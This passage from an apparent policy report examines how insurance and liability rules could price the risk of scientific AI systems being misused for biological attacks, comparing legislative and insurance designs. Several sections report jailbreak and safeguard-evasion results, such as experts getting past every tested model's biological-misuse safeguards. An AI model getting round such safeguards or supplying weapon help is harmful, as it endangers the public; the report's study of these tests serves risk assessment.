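With $50 billion of harm and invented figures of a 30% chance and a 50% share, the expected liability is $7.5 billion. In the model used earlier, an uninsured operator with enough assets to pay would spend about $40 million a year on precaution instead of $78 million, and the yearly chance of harm would rise from 0.04% to 0.27%. Uncertain liability can therefore weaken an operator's incentive to take precautions as much as a cap would.

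Under a negligence rule, the insurer pays only if misuse happens and a jury then decides that the operator was careless, so the risk it prices differs slightly from the danger itself. A system that gives attackers a lot of help may be cheap to insure if its operator follows every accepted practice, even though accepted practice may be a poor guide to safety while nobody knows which precautions work.

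### How likely is misuse, and how much harm would it do?

Insurers usually learn how to price a new risk by selling small policies and waiting for claims. Trout points out that they cannot do this if the first claim may be ruinous. They then have to model how a loss would happen, or leave the market. Modeling misuse means estimating how many people would try to cause mass harm, how many of them would get help from the AI system, and how often that help would make the difference between failure and success.

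#### What experts expect

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical problem-solving. It fell back to about 0.4% if developers also guarded their models well and companies that make DNA to order had to screen orders.

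The last of these figures may be the most useful to an insurer, because it implies that the experts think precautions remove most of the added danger. But the estimate combines safeguards on AI with screening by DNA companies, which an AI operator does not control. An insurer that lowered the operator's premium to reflect the whole reduction would charge too little.

The median expert also expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. But a test the institute ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, suggested that one model had reached it by April 2025. An insurer that had priced by the experts' timetable would have charged for a much weaker system than its customer was running.

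The figures cover the whole world, every AI system, and accidents as well as attacks, whereas an insurer needs a figure for one operator. If AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk and a dozen equally exposed systems share that increase, each accounts for 0.1 points a year. Nobody knows whether a dozen is the right number. A scientific system that biologists prefer to all others might account for far more than an equal share, and one with strict customer checks might account for far less.

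The size of the loss is somewhat easier to estimate. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it evaluates safety rules. At that rate, 100,000 deaths amount to $1.3 trillion, not counting illness or closed businesses. Courts do not calculate damages this way and many victims might live abroad, so the operator's legal bill could be much smaller than the harm.

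#### What trials with novices found

Experiments can test one part of the chain, whether AI helps people without training. The research group Active Site ran the most realistic published trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It randomly assigned 153 novices to eight weeks of laboratory work with either AI and the internet or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, so the trial found no sign that AI helped novices complete the whole series. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical single task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

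That range is too wide for an insurer to set a price. Suppose an attack needed five separate steps and AI changed the chance of success at each by the same factor. The whole attack would be about 5 times as likely to succeed under the middle estimate, less than a quarter as likely at the low end, and more than 120 times as likely at the high end. Real steps are not so independent, and no chance can exceed 100%, but small errors in the estimates for single steps still compound into very large errors in the estimate for the whole attack.

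*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by a team including Scale AI and SecureBio, found that novices with AI answered computer-based questions about four times as accurately as novices without it. This differs from the first trial's result but is compatible with it, because answering a question about biology does not require the manual skill that laboratory work does. A scientific AI system mainly supplies answers, so it would remove the lack of knowledge that the second trial measured but leave much of the lack of manual skill that the first measured.

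Both trials also have limits that matter to an insurer. Active Site tested models from mid-2025, which later models have surpassed. Neither trial shows how much a system helps a trained scientist, who already has the manual skill and might gain more from a very good adviser.

#### Pricing dangerous research

Biologists have argued for years about a similar problem. Some laboratories make viruses more transmissible to understand pandemics, and critics fear an accident or misuse could start one. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, proposed adding the expected harm to the cost of the research. An official risk assessment or compulsory liability insurance could set the price. A funder would then compare a project's scientific merit with its full cost to society, including the risk, without putting a figure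 on the benefits.

The proposal suits scientific AI in some ways. The benefits of a system that answers scientific questions are even harder to add up than those of one experiment, so a method that needs only an estimate of the risk is attractive. Pricing that risk would also give scientists a reason to choose a safer way of answering the same question.

Its weakness is that the price depends almost entirely on a probability that experts dispute. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) estimated that a year of such work in one laboratory causes between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths. Ron Fouchier, who ran some of the disputed experiments, replied that a pandemic from his laboratory was likely less than once in 33 billion years. At $1 million per death, Lipsitch and Inglesby's low estimate gives a charge of $2 billion a year, which would end the research. Fouchier's estimate gives at most about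 $42,000 a year, even if the pandemic killed 1.4 billion people.

Compulsory insurance would reduce this disagreement to a single number, but not necessarily a better one. An insurer whose policy stops at a few billion dollars has no reason to work out whether a pandemic would kill one million people or one billion. An official assessment could count the harm above the limit, but officials do not lose their own money if they get it wrong.

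Insurers could improve their loss estimates without waiting for a disaster. Under the US terrorism insurance programme, they estimate what they would pay out after hypothetical attacks, such as a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes the same exercise for AI catastrophes. The results would help show which policies would pay out and how many would do so at once, but insurers would still need another way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

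### Telling a careful operator from a careless one

An insurer can reward precautions without knowing the exact danger if it can tell which operators take better ones. The evidence is most encouraging on this point. The table lists four things an insurer could check. A model's weights are the numbers that make up the trained system, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

| Precaution | What an insurer could measure | What it still would not know |
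|---|---|---|
| Access checks | How many customers the operator has identified, and how often testers with false papers get in | How many dangerous people apply |
| Query monitoring | How long skilled testers need to get forbidden help | How long a real attacker would keep trying |
| Protection of the weights | What kind of thief the security could stop | Who is trying to steal them |
| Outside tests of the model | How much help it gives with its safeguards removed | Whether that help would decide the outcome of an attack |

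Query monitoring has the best published measurements. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports Anthropic's test of a set of filters on 10,000 artificial attempts to trick a Claude model into giving forbidden help. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them. With the filters, the model refused only 0.38 percentage points more of its ordinary traffic, but it cost almost a quarter more to run.

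An underwriter needs more than a company's test of its own product, and artificial attempts at misuse may be easier to stop than those of a determined person. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested safeguards independently. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way round the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. They eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

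An insurer could write "hours of expert effort" into a contract. This is a better measure than a questionnaire because the operator can't raise it by ticking a box. Turning it into a discount is harder, because seven hours is about 40 times as long as 10 minutes but doesn't necessarily make the risk 40 times smaller. The risk might hardly change if the only people who would attempt a massacre are willing to spend weeks trying, or it might almost disappear if most of them give up in an afternoon.

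In the computer-based trial, nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the models' safeguards, which is a reason for caution about relying on safeguards in ordinary use. Legitimate science overlaps with dangerous science, so the developers may have been willing to give some of those answers, and an insurer would need to know which ones.

Insurers could use *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND study by the security researcher Sella Nevo and colleagues, to assess the risk of theft. It lists 38 ways to steal a model and describes five levels of security, from one that stops amateurs to one that might stop the most capable governments. An inspector could place an operator on that scale. Much of what it covers is equipment and procedures that an inspector can see, as with fire doors or sprinklers, which fits Shavell's point that insurers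 observe devices better than conduct.

The tests that AI companies usually publish are less useful. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argues that they mostly measure accuracy on fixed sets of questions and suit underwriting poorly, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*. The problem is worse for misuse, because a high score on a biology test shows that the system is good at biology, which may be a reason to charge the operator a higher premium.

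Gallagher Re also doubts how much access checks protect the public. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, but the UK institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on the same tests of offensive hacking. The broker describes Chinese developers as roughly six months behind American ones. If an attacker can wait six months and use another system, an operator with strict checks may still be protected from liability, and so get a discount, long after the checks have stopped protecting the public.

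Inspections would also have to keep up with changes to the product. A nuclear plant changes little from year to year, but an AI operator may replace its model several times during one annual policy. Insurers already have tools for customers who change quickly, and LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the example of devices that record how a motorist drives. An AI operator could regularly report similar data, such as how many accounts it closed and how soon after the first suspicious question. The insurer would have to audit these figures, since the operator controls the records.

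### Who would sell the cover?

AI developers already have ordinary business insurance, and Trout describes three kinds that might cover a claim about AI. Professional liability insurance for technology companies covers bad advice or faulty code, general liability insurance covers injuries and property damage, and cyber insurance sometimes covers security failures. Very few of these policies mention AI, but brokers generally expect them to cover most losses AI has caused so far, partly because courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour.

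Insurers have begun to clarify their policy wording. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage and injuries such as defamation from general liability cover when they arise out of generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only injuries such as defamation, and CG 35 08 excludes injury and damage from cover for a company's products and finished work.

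Scientific AI would probably fall within the exclusions, even though it has no goals and writes no advertisements. According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), the form defines generative AI as a trained system that can create "content or responses", including text and code, and an answer to a scientist's question is a response. An operator whose system returned only a probability might argue that the definition doesn't cover it, but few operators would want to rely on that argument.

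These exclusions are spreading, though nobody yet knows how far. A lawyer Jergler interviewed has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use them. Regulators have reportedly approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI damage, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. Approval only permits an insurer to use an exclusion, and many may not be using theirs yet. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September 2026.

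For a catastrophe, the new exclusions may matter less than the old ones. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude acts resembling war, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also cap the payout on any one claim at much less than the policy's total limit. An operator might therefore have little or no cover for serious misuse, whatever the policy's wording on AI.

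The timing of cover could leave another gap. Some policies cover events that happen during the policy year, while others cover only claims made during it. If somebody stole a model this year and used it in an attack three years later, an operator that had held the second kind of policy but had since lost its cover might have no insurer for the claim.

#### How much can a developer buy?

Published limits on AI insurance are small. Semafor reported that OpenAI had arranged as much as $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon, although sources disputed the figure. That amount would pay for 0.6% of a $50 billion disaster. Econofact, a site that explains economic research, says that insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents, and that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to cover claims themselves.

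Anthropic gave the fullest public statement by a developer in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, which it must publish before selling shares. The company warned that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to EconoTimes.

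A company has good reason to overstate risks in such a document, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger they knew about. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors take up 93 of the document's 335 pages. The warning about insurance is still informative, because it agrees with what brokers say and Anthropic gains nothing commercially by telling customers that it may be underinsured. The warning doesn't state how much cover Anthropic has, what that cover costs, or whether the company declined an offer of more.

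Anthropic had to pay part of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement itself because its insurance did not fully cover it, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The company's IPO filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover somebody else's losses without an upper limit. Copyright claims are a different risk from misuse, but they draw on the same company's assets, and an insurer has to consider what else its customer may owe.

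Insurers' capital limits how much they can cover. Trout puts the surplus of all American property and casualty insurers, the money they hold beyond what they expect to pay, at about $1.1 trillion. A single $1 trillion claim would use up about 90% of it, so he puts the ceiling for one company at only about $20 billion.

An attack would also lead to claims under other policies. The company that insures the operator may also insure the victims' lives, their employers and the shops that have to close. Its total losses from one misuse of the system could be many times the limit on the operator's policy, so a prudent insurer would sell the operator less cover.

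Anthropic's finances have also weakened the case for insuring large developers. In 2025 Trout counted it among the start-ups that a $20 billion liability might bankrupt. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it has since raised about $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand, although it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. Such a company can already pay far more than any insurer would cover, so insurance would add little to the money available for victims. For a small research organisation, the same policy could supply nearly all of that money.

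### A worked premium

Suppose a scientific AI system has a 0.1% chance each year of enabling a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is then $1 billion a year. Both inputs are rounded. The probability is close to each system's share if the added risk the experts estimated were divided equally among a dozen systems, and $1 trillion is close to the value of 100,000 lives.

Suppose the law requires the operator to buy a $2 billion policy, nearly seven times the largest reported limit for OpenAI. The insurer would have a 0.1% chance each year of paying $2 billion, so the policy would cover $2 million of the expected annual harm, or 0.2%. The operator and the public would bear the other 99.8%. If a court would hold the operator liable only 30% of the time, the insurer's expected payment would fall to $600,000 a year, plus legal costs.

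The market price would be much higher. Trout has heard from insurers that premiums might be 6% to 10% of the limit, though for smaller policies. At that rate, the $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, or 60 to 100 times the expected payment for the disaster. A nuclear site with one reactor pays a premium of about 0.2% of its limit.

The policy also pays for smaller harms, which may happen much more often than the disaster, so we can't conclude from the price that the insurer thinks the disaster is 60 to 100 times as likely as the experts do. If the insurer expects to pay out 60 cents of each dollar of premium, a price of $120 million is consistent with no chance of a catastrophe and a 3.6% yearly chance of an ordinary claim that uses up the limit.

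| What might happen | Expected harm per year | Expected payment on a $2 billion policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% chance of $1 trillion | $1 billion | $2 million |
| 0.05% chance of $1 trillion | $500 million | $1 million |
| 0.1% chance of $2 billion | $2 million | $2 million |
| 3.6% chance of $2 billion | $72 million | $72 million |

The insurer would charge the same for the risks in the table's first and third rows, although the expected harm from one is 500 times that from the other. This would be true however skilled the insurer was, because the policy pays at most $2 billion in both cases.

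The price might not even measure the chance of a claim. Suppose the insurer must hold enough capital to pay the full $2 billion, and its investors want an extra 6% a year for putting that money at risk. Then, in millions of dollars:

premium = expected payment + 0.06 × (2,000 − premium)

With an expected payment of $2 million, the premium is about $115 million, or about $184 million if investors want a 10% return. Nearly all of a price between $120 million and $200 million could therefore be the cost of tying up capital. Doubling the chance of the disaster to 0.2% would raise the premium by less than $2 million. An insurer with many unrelated policies would hold less capital for this one, but losses from attacks often occur together.

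A quoted price would still show that a company with its own money at stake was willing to cover the operator on stated conditions. If the same insurer quoted one operator $120 million and another $200 million for identical cover, the difference would also show that the insurer thought the second more likely to cost it money. The reason could be weak security or simply more customers, as with cyber premiums, so a regulator would need to see how the insurer arrived at the two prices.

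Such a premium would be minor for a large developer. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes, so even a $200 million premium would be about 0.6% of a year's revenue at that pace. A research institute with a budget of $50 million could not pay that much and would have to stop offering its system, however careful it was.

For prevention, an insurer's discounts matter more than its price. Suppose a precaution costs $20 million a year and halves the chance of the disaster, which saves the public $500 million a year in expected harm but reduces the insurer's expected payment by only $1 million. If the insurer passes on only that $1 million, the discount is too small to give the operator a financial reason to take the precaution. If the insurer halves the whole premium because it regards the operator as half as dangerous, the operator saves $60 million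 to $100 million and should take the precaution. Trout's 6% to 10% doesn't show which discount an insurer would offer.

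## Designs for financial responsibility in AI law

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Proposals about who should pay after a catastrophe are further from becoming law, and they differ sharply. Some would make developers liable without limit, an Illinois bill would exempt them from nearly all liability for the worst harms, and several borrow parts of the Price-Anderson Act.

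### Liability rules without insurance

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures from a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. It would treat building and releasing frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, so a developer would owe damages for a catastrophe even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It has no liability cap.

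The bill applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run and whose model can do at least two kinds of intellectual work. A program that only predicts how proteins fold would be exempt, but a general scientific AI system of that size probably would not be. If several developers helped to build the model, victims could collect the full damages from any of them. The bill also covers companies that manage the developer's work from day to day, so a parent company could not easily avoid liability by using a subsidiary with few assets.

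The best argument for strict liability here is that victims cannot prove carelessness when the developer keeps the records private. The Future of Life Institute makes this argument in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the case for the bill. The institute gives help with a bioweapon as an example of catastrophic harm, so it evidently means the bill to cover misuse. The bill itself is less clear. It rules out the defence that a model acted autonomously, which hardly matters for a system without goals, but not the defence that a human criminal caused the harm.

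The bill's main weakness is that it requires no insurance, so it would do little to make a judgment-proof developer more careful.

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 uses almost the same threshold for the opposite purpose. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that critical harms start at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, and include harm from biological and chemical weapons. The bill could therefore shield a careless developer from lawsuits if its system helped someone kill 100 people, while leaving it open to them if the death toll were 50.

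OpenAI supported SB 3444, saying that it would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Outsiders could examine the published protocols, and developers would still have to avoid recklessness. But the bill lacks the large fund for victims that the Price-Anderson Act provides in return for its liability cap. Munis found no provision for enforcing the safety plans, and experts thought the bill unlikely to pass. It was still in committee in late March 2026. In July the governor signed a different AI bill, which follows the California and New York laws (Dougherty, 2026, *Illinois Governor Signs AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*).

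Federal policy is unsettled too. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new safety rules. Legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough. In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It concerns harm done by AI agents, so it might not help people harmed by someone misusing a system that only answers questions. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The override could defeat the Future of Life Institute's plan to work through the states.

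In November a White House task force recommended easing liability to encourage companies to disclose AI incidents (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). Insurers need such disclosures. Protecting only the act of reporting would do little harm to incentives, because a company could safely disclose a near miss but would remain liable if its system later helped someone commit an attack.

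### Unlimited liability and punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argued for uncapped strict liability and compulsory insurance. He also wanted courts to award punitive damages when a system caused a modest harm that could easily have been much worse.

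Weil proposes punitive damages for the risk of disasters too large for any company or insurer to pay for. A company would owe these damages when a smaller incident reveals that risk, while the company can still pay.

Suppose misuse of a system has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and the operator and its insurer could pay $50 billion. The harm they could not pay for averages $950 million a year. If smaller attacks, each doing $500 million of harm, happen once every 20 years on average, courts would have to award $19 billion in punitive damages for each one to make up for that shortfall.

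Punitive awards for small attacks would give even a very rich operator a reason to prevent harm too large for it to pay for. This works only if the same precautions prevent both small and large attacks, and if small attacks come first. If small attacks happened once in 200 years, the punitive award would have to be $190 billion, which the operator could not pay.

The law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil would drop that condition. The Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages will be constitutional, and the award in this example is 38 times the harm. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and experts and insurers cannot agree on that number.

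Even without the punitive damages, Weil's design is a serious alternative to Price-Anderson. It combines a large compulsory policy with unlimited liability above it, which the earlier care model supports. In practice, the design depends on whether investors would fund companies that faced such liability. AI developers have raised very large sums with no cap in place, which suggests that many investors would, although courts have not yet held a developer liable for a catastrophe.

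### Trout's cap and his mutual

In 2024 Trout proposed a design much closer to the nuclear one. Developers would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Lawmakers could define these occurrences by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure or the type of threat, such as a biological weapon. Developers would have to carry insurance and would give up most defences.

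Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer. Trout expects this to reduce litigation and let insurers commit more money to each developer, since they would not have to reserve any for claims against its suppliers. American nuclear law does not go quite so far, because a supplier can still be liable even though the operator's cover pays the claim.

Exclusive liability suits misuse less well than reactor accidents, because other organizations can often prevent misuse. A cloud provider might notice someone copying the model, a university laboratory could keep outsiders from using its account, and a company that makes DNA to order could check the buyer before filling a dangerous order. If only the developer is liable, these organizations have less reason to be careful. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting victims collect from the developer's insurer, which could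 then recover money from any other organization at fault.

In 2025 Trout focused on who should sell the insurance. He warned against requiring a wide range of companies to buy policies of around $100 million with the usual exclusions, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest developers would satisfy the rule through their own captive insurers.

He would apply the requirement only to a few developers of the most advanced models, and only to specified catastrophes. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover. The policy could not exclude biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear harm, or the failure of critical infrastructure. The insurer would need a strong financial rating, and a pure captive would not qualify.

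Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to stop offering this cover somewhere above $500 million. He therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, and to warn them that if they fail to agree, it will make insurance companies sell the cover jointly at a much higher price.

A mutual would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers to assess risks, but it would be fragile at first. If five members each paid 6% to 10% of a $2 billion limit, the mutual would collect $600 million to $1 billion a year. It would need two to three claim-free years to collect enough to pay one full claim, so members would have to put in capital at the start or promise to pay more after a disaster.

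Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, add that a mutual insurer could investigate incidents properly, whereas most lawsuits end in settlements that don't establish what went wrong. Shipowners have insured one another's liabilities through mutual clubs since 1855, which shows that competitors can sustain such an arrangement.

Trout's own analysis raises the most troubling objection to the mutual. Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a company by the accepted practice of its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry can therefore keep claims down by keeping accepted practice undemanding. It would make sure every member met the standard but might resist raising it. Developers who own their insurer would have the same interest. Strict liability removes this problem, so a mutual for AI developers is probably worth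 having only under strict liability.

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could tell which AI companies are riskier. Trout agrees this will be hard but replies that insurers can refuse to cover a company that lacks a given safeguard, even if they cannot work out how much the safeguard should change the premium. He adds that even a crude premium based on size would restrain expansion, though it would give an operator no reason to screen its existing customers better.

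Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could benefit from an insurance mandate. The company did not fund his 2025 article, and the mutual insurer he prefers might compete with the company. But his estimates of what insurers would charge come from private conversations that nobody else can check.

### Making competitors pay the remainder

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that frontier AI developers pool liability without an insurer. If one caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the others would have to pay the rest. American states protect the customers of failed insurance companies in much the same way.

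Under Friedman's version, a developer worth $10 billion that caused $50 billion of harm would lose everything it had, and its competitors would owe the remaining $40 billion. Under a flat nuclear-style pool, competitors start paying once the first policy runs out, even if the company responsible is still rich. Friedman's version therefore does less to weaken the responsible company's incentive to prevent harm, because the company has as much to lose as it would without the pool. It also gives competitors a strong reason to watch that company.

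Friedman admits that it might sometimes be unwise to let the company fail, for example if it is close to an important safety discovery. Competitors could then pay before it fails, but he would treat the money as a loan, and the government could also deny the company grants and legal protections.

Each competitor's share would depend on its "riskiness", which Friedman suggests estimating from computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These figures measure a company's size better than its caution. A developer that doubled its spending on customer checks would owe the same share, and would owe more if its good reputation attracted more customers. The formula would work better if it included test results, such as how long skilled testers take to get past each company's safeguards.

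Friedman proposes no upper limit on what competitors would owe. He cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and owing even a small fraction of that could bankrupt the whole industry. Investors in a careful company might reasonably object to unlimited liability for harm caused by a rival they cannot control. Friedman expects developers to respond by agreeing on safety standards and outside audits, and would exempt those agreements from antitrust law if necessary. Developers would still need a way to make a reluctant member accept an audit.

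### Public money and private inspectors

Several designs include government support because private insurers cannot cover the largest losses. Henson's *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a scheme like Price-Anderson, with its own pricing model and oversight. Its examples include self-driving vehicles and risk tools in health care, which cause harm more often and on a smaller scale than misuse of scientific AI would. Stetler's *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes mandatory private insurance, a shared industry pool for losses above that coverage, and federal reinsurance for losses above both.

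The strongest argument for public money is that victims could be paid even after a disaster that ruined every developer. The danger, as with the terrorism backstop, is that developers would get the protection free and lose most of their reason to prevent the loss. At the 0.125% yearly chance of disaster in the earlier care model, a public promise to pay the last $14 billion of a $16 billion liability would be worth $17.5 million a year. Charging a fee for the promise would help only if developers with better safeguards paid less.

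In September 2026 CSIS published four proposals by Gregory Allen for building an AI insurance market. They include a federal backstop on the Price-Anderson model, introduced in stages, and licensed verifiers who would check how AI companies manage their risks. The government's share of nuclear liability eventually fell to nothing, which is an encouraging precedent for a temporary backstop, but it fell largely because utilities kept building reactors that could share the cost. The AI industry may not gain many more large developers, in which case each would have to take on a bigger share as the government withdrew.

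Verifiers would address cyber insurers' failure to check what their customers told them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that a verifier loses no money when it approves a dangerous company. It prefers compulsory insurance, noting that American car insurers fund an institute that rates car safety because they must pay for crashes. But many cyber insurers relied on questionnaires even though they also had money at stake. An insurer that hired licensed verifiers, instead of letting developers choose them, would combine its own financial interest with their expertise.

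### Bonds and the space-launch rule

Investors could supply some of the money that insurers will not. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), which Weil co-wrote, proposes catastrophe bonds for AI developers and suggests that regulators could require the bonds for a licence. Investors put money into a separate company that holds it in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly return, but they lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens.

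The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want a further four to six times that amount for taking the risk:

yearly cost = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the cover

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their payments could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is at most 1% of the losses from a $50 billion disaster, though according to the article, the market will probably grow to several billion dollars if regulators require the bonds.

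An independent index of safety practices would set part of each developer's payment. A developer that halved its $10 million payment would save $5 million a year, which could pay for some extra security but not for the larger precautions in the earlier examples. The index would matter more if the market grew.

The hardest part is deciding when the bond pays. Waiting for a court judgment is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as a certain number of deaths from a toxin, is faster, but the bond might pay after an attack in which the developer's system played no part. The article also considers paying when AI losses across the industry exceed a set level, which avoids arguments about whose system was responsible but weakens each developer's incentive. If nobody bought the bonds, the article would take this as a sign that the danger was greater than developers assumed, but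 investors might equally be refusing because they did not understand the terms.

An ordinary bond, pledged by the operator and held by the regulator, could serve the narrower purpose of penalizing specific violations. The operator might forfeit $100 million if it hid the theft of its model or gave customers it had not checked access to dangerous answers. The regulator would need to prove only the violation, not that the system had contributed to an attack. The drilling bonds in Texas worked similarly, because plugging a well was a definite duty that an inspector could check.

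American space-launch law offers a different way to set the amount of cover. Under Part 440 of Title 14 of the federal regulations, the Federal Aviation Administration calculates a "maximum probable loss" for each licensed launch. For harm to the public, this is the largest loss with at least a one in ten million chance. The launch company must insure against that loss or prove it can pay, up to $500 million or the most that insurers offer at reasonable cost, whichever is lower.

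If claims against a launch company exceed its required cover, the government may, with Congress's approval of the money, pay up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 prices, or roughly $4 billion today. The company is liable for any claims above that amount, so its liability is not capped. The government does not pay for harm caused by the company's wilful misconduct.

The calculation works for rockets because engineers know roughly where debris could fall and how many people live there. Nobody can estimate the harm from AI misuse in a comparable way. If a scientific AI system had a 0.1% yearly chance of enabling a $1 trillion disaster, its maximum probable loss would be at least $1 trillion under the launch standard. The $500 million ceiling would then set the amount of insurance, which would cover 0.05% of the harm.

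The rule sets a separate insurance requirement for each launch, which may be its most useful feature for AI. A launch company can reduce its required insurance by choosing a safer route. An AI regulator could similarly base required insurance on what a system can do and who can use it, so an operator would need less if it withheld the most dangerous answers or served fewer customers.

The table compares what victims might receive under several of these designs. It assumes that misuse causes $50 billion of harm, that one developer with $2 billion in assets was careless but not reckless, and that a court holds the developer liable wherever the law allows.

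| Design | Who owes the damages | Who monitors before the harm | Money for victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute bill | The developer | Nobody with money at stake, apart from the developer | $2 billion |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Nobody | The public, by reading the developer's reports | None |
| Weil's unlimited liability | The developer | Its insurer | $2 billion plus the required insurance |
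| Trout's 2025 mandate | The developer | A mutual or forced pool | $4 billion |
| Friedman's shared liability | The developer, then its competitors | The competitors | $50 billion, if they can pay |
| Space-launch rule applied to AI | The developer | The regulator and the insurer | About $6.5 billion, if Congress approves the public share |

Friedman's design does best for victims because it uses the wealth of the whole industry. It could also do the most damage to careful companies.

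### What changes between reactors and AI

An AI pool copied directly from the nuclear one would have far fewer members. Five AI operators would each have to contribute $3 billion to match the $15 billion in retrospective premiums from 95 reactors. If the operator that caused the disaster could not pay, the other four would each have to contribute $3.75 billion.

The richest developers could pay that much today, but they might find it harder after a disaster, when the pool would collect the money. Customers could leave, share prices could fall and regulators could restrict every company's systems at once. Electric utilities face less of this danger because people still need electricity after an accident. An AI pool should therefore hold some money in advance, even though this costs members more than a promise to pay later.

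AI developers also compete with one another more directly than most American utilities did when they founded their inspection body, INPO. A utility with a local monopoly lost few customers by showing its methods to a utility in another state, whereas an AI developer's methods may be its most valuable secrets. Peer inspection could still work if the inspectors were independent staff who could not share commercial information, but this would remove some of the pressure that utilities felt when their own engineers and executives saw one another's failings.

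Reddy adds in a blog essay that AI systems change faster than reactor designs did and that harm is harder to trace to them. Reddy suggests transparency rules and legal presumptions about causation to make claims possible.

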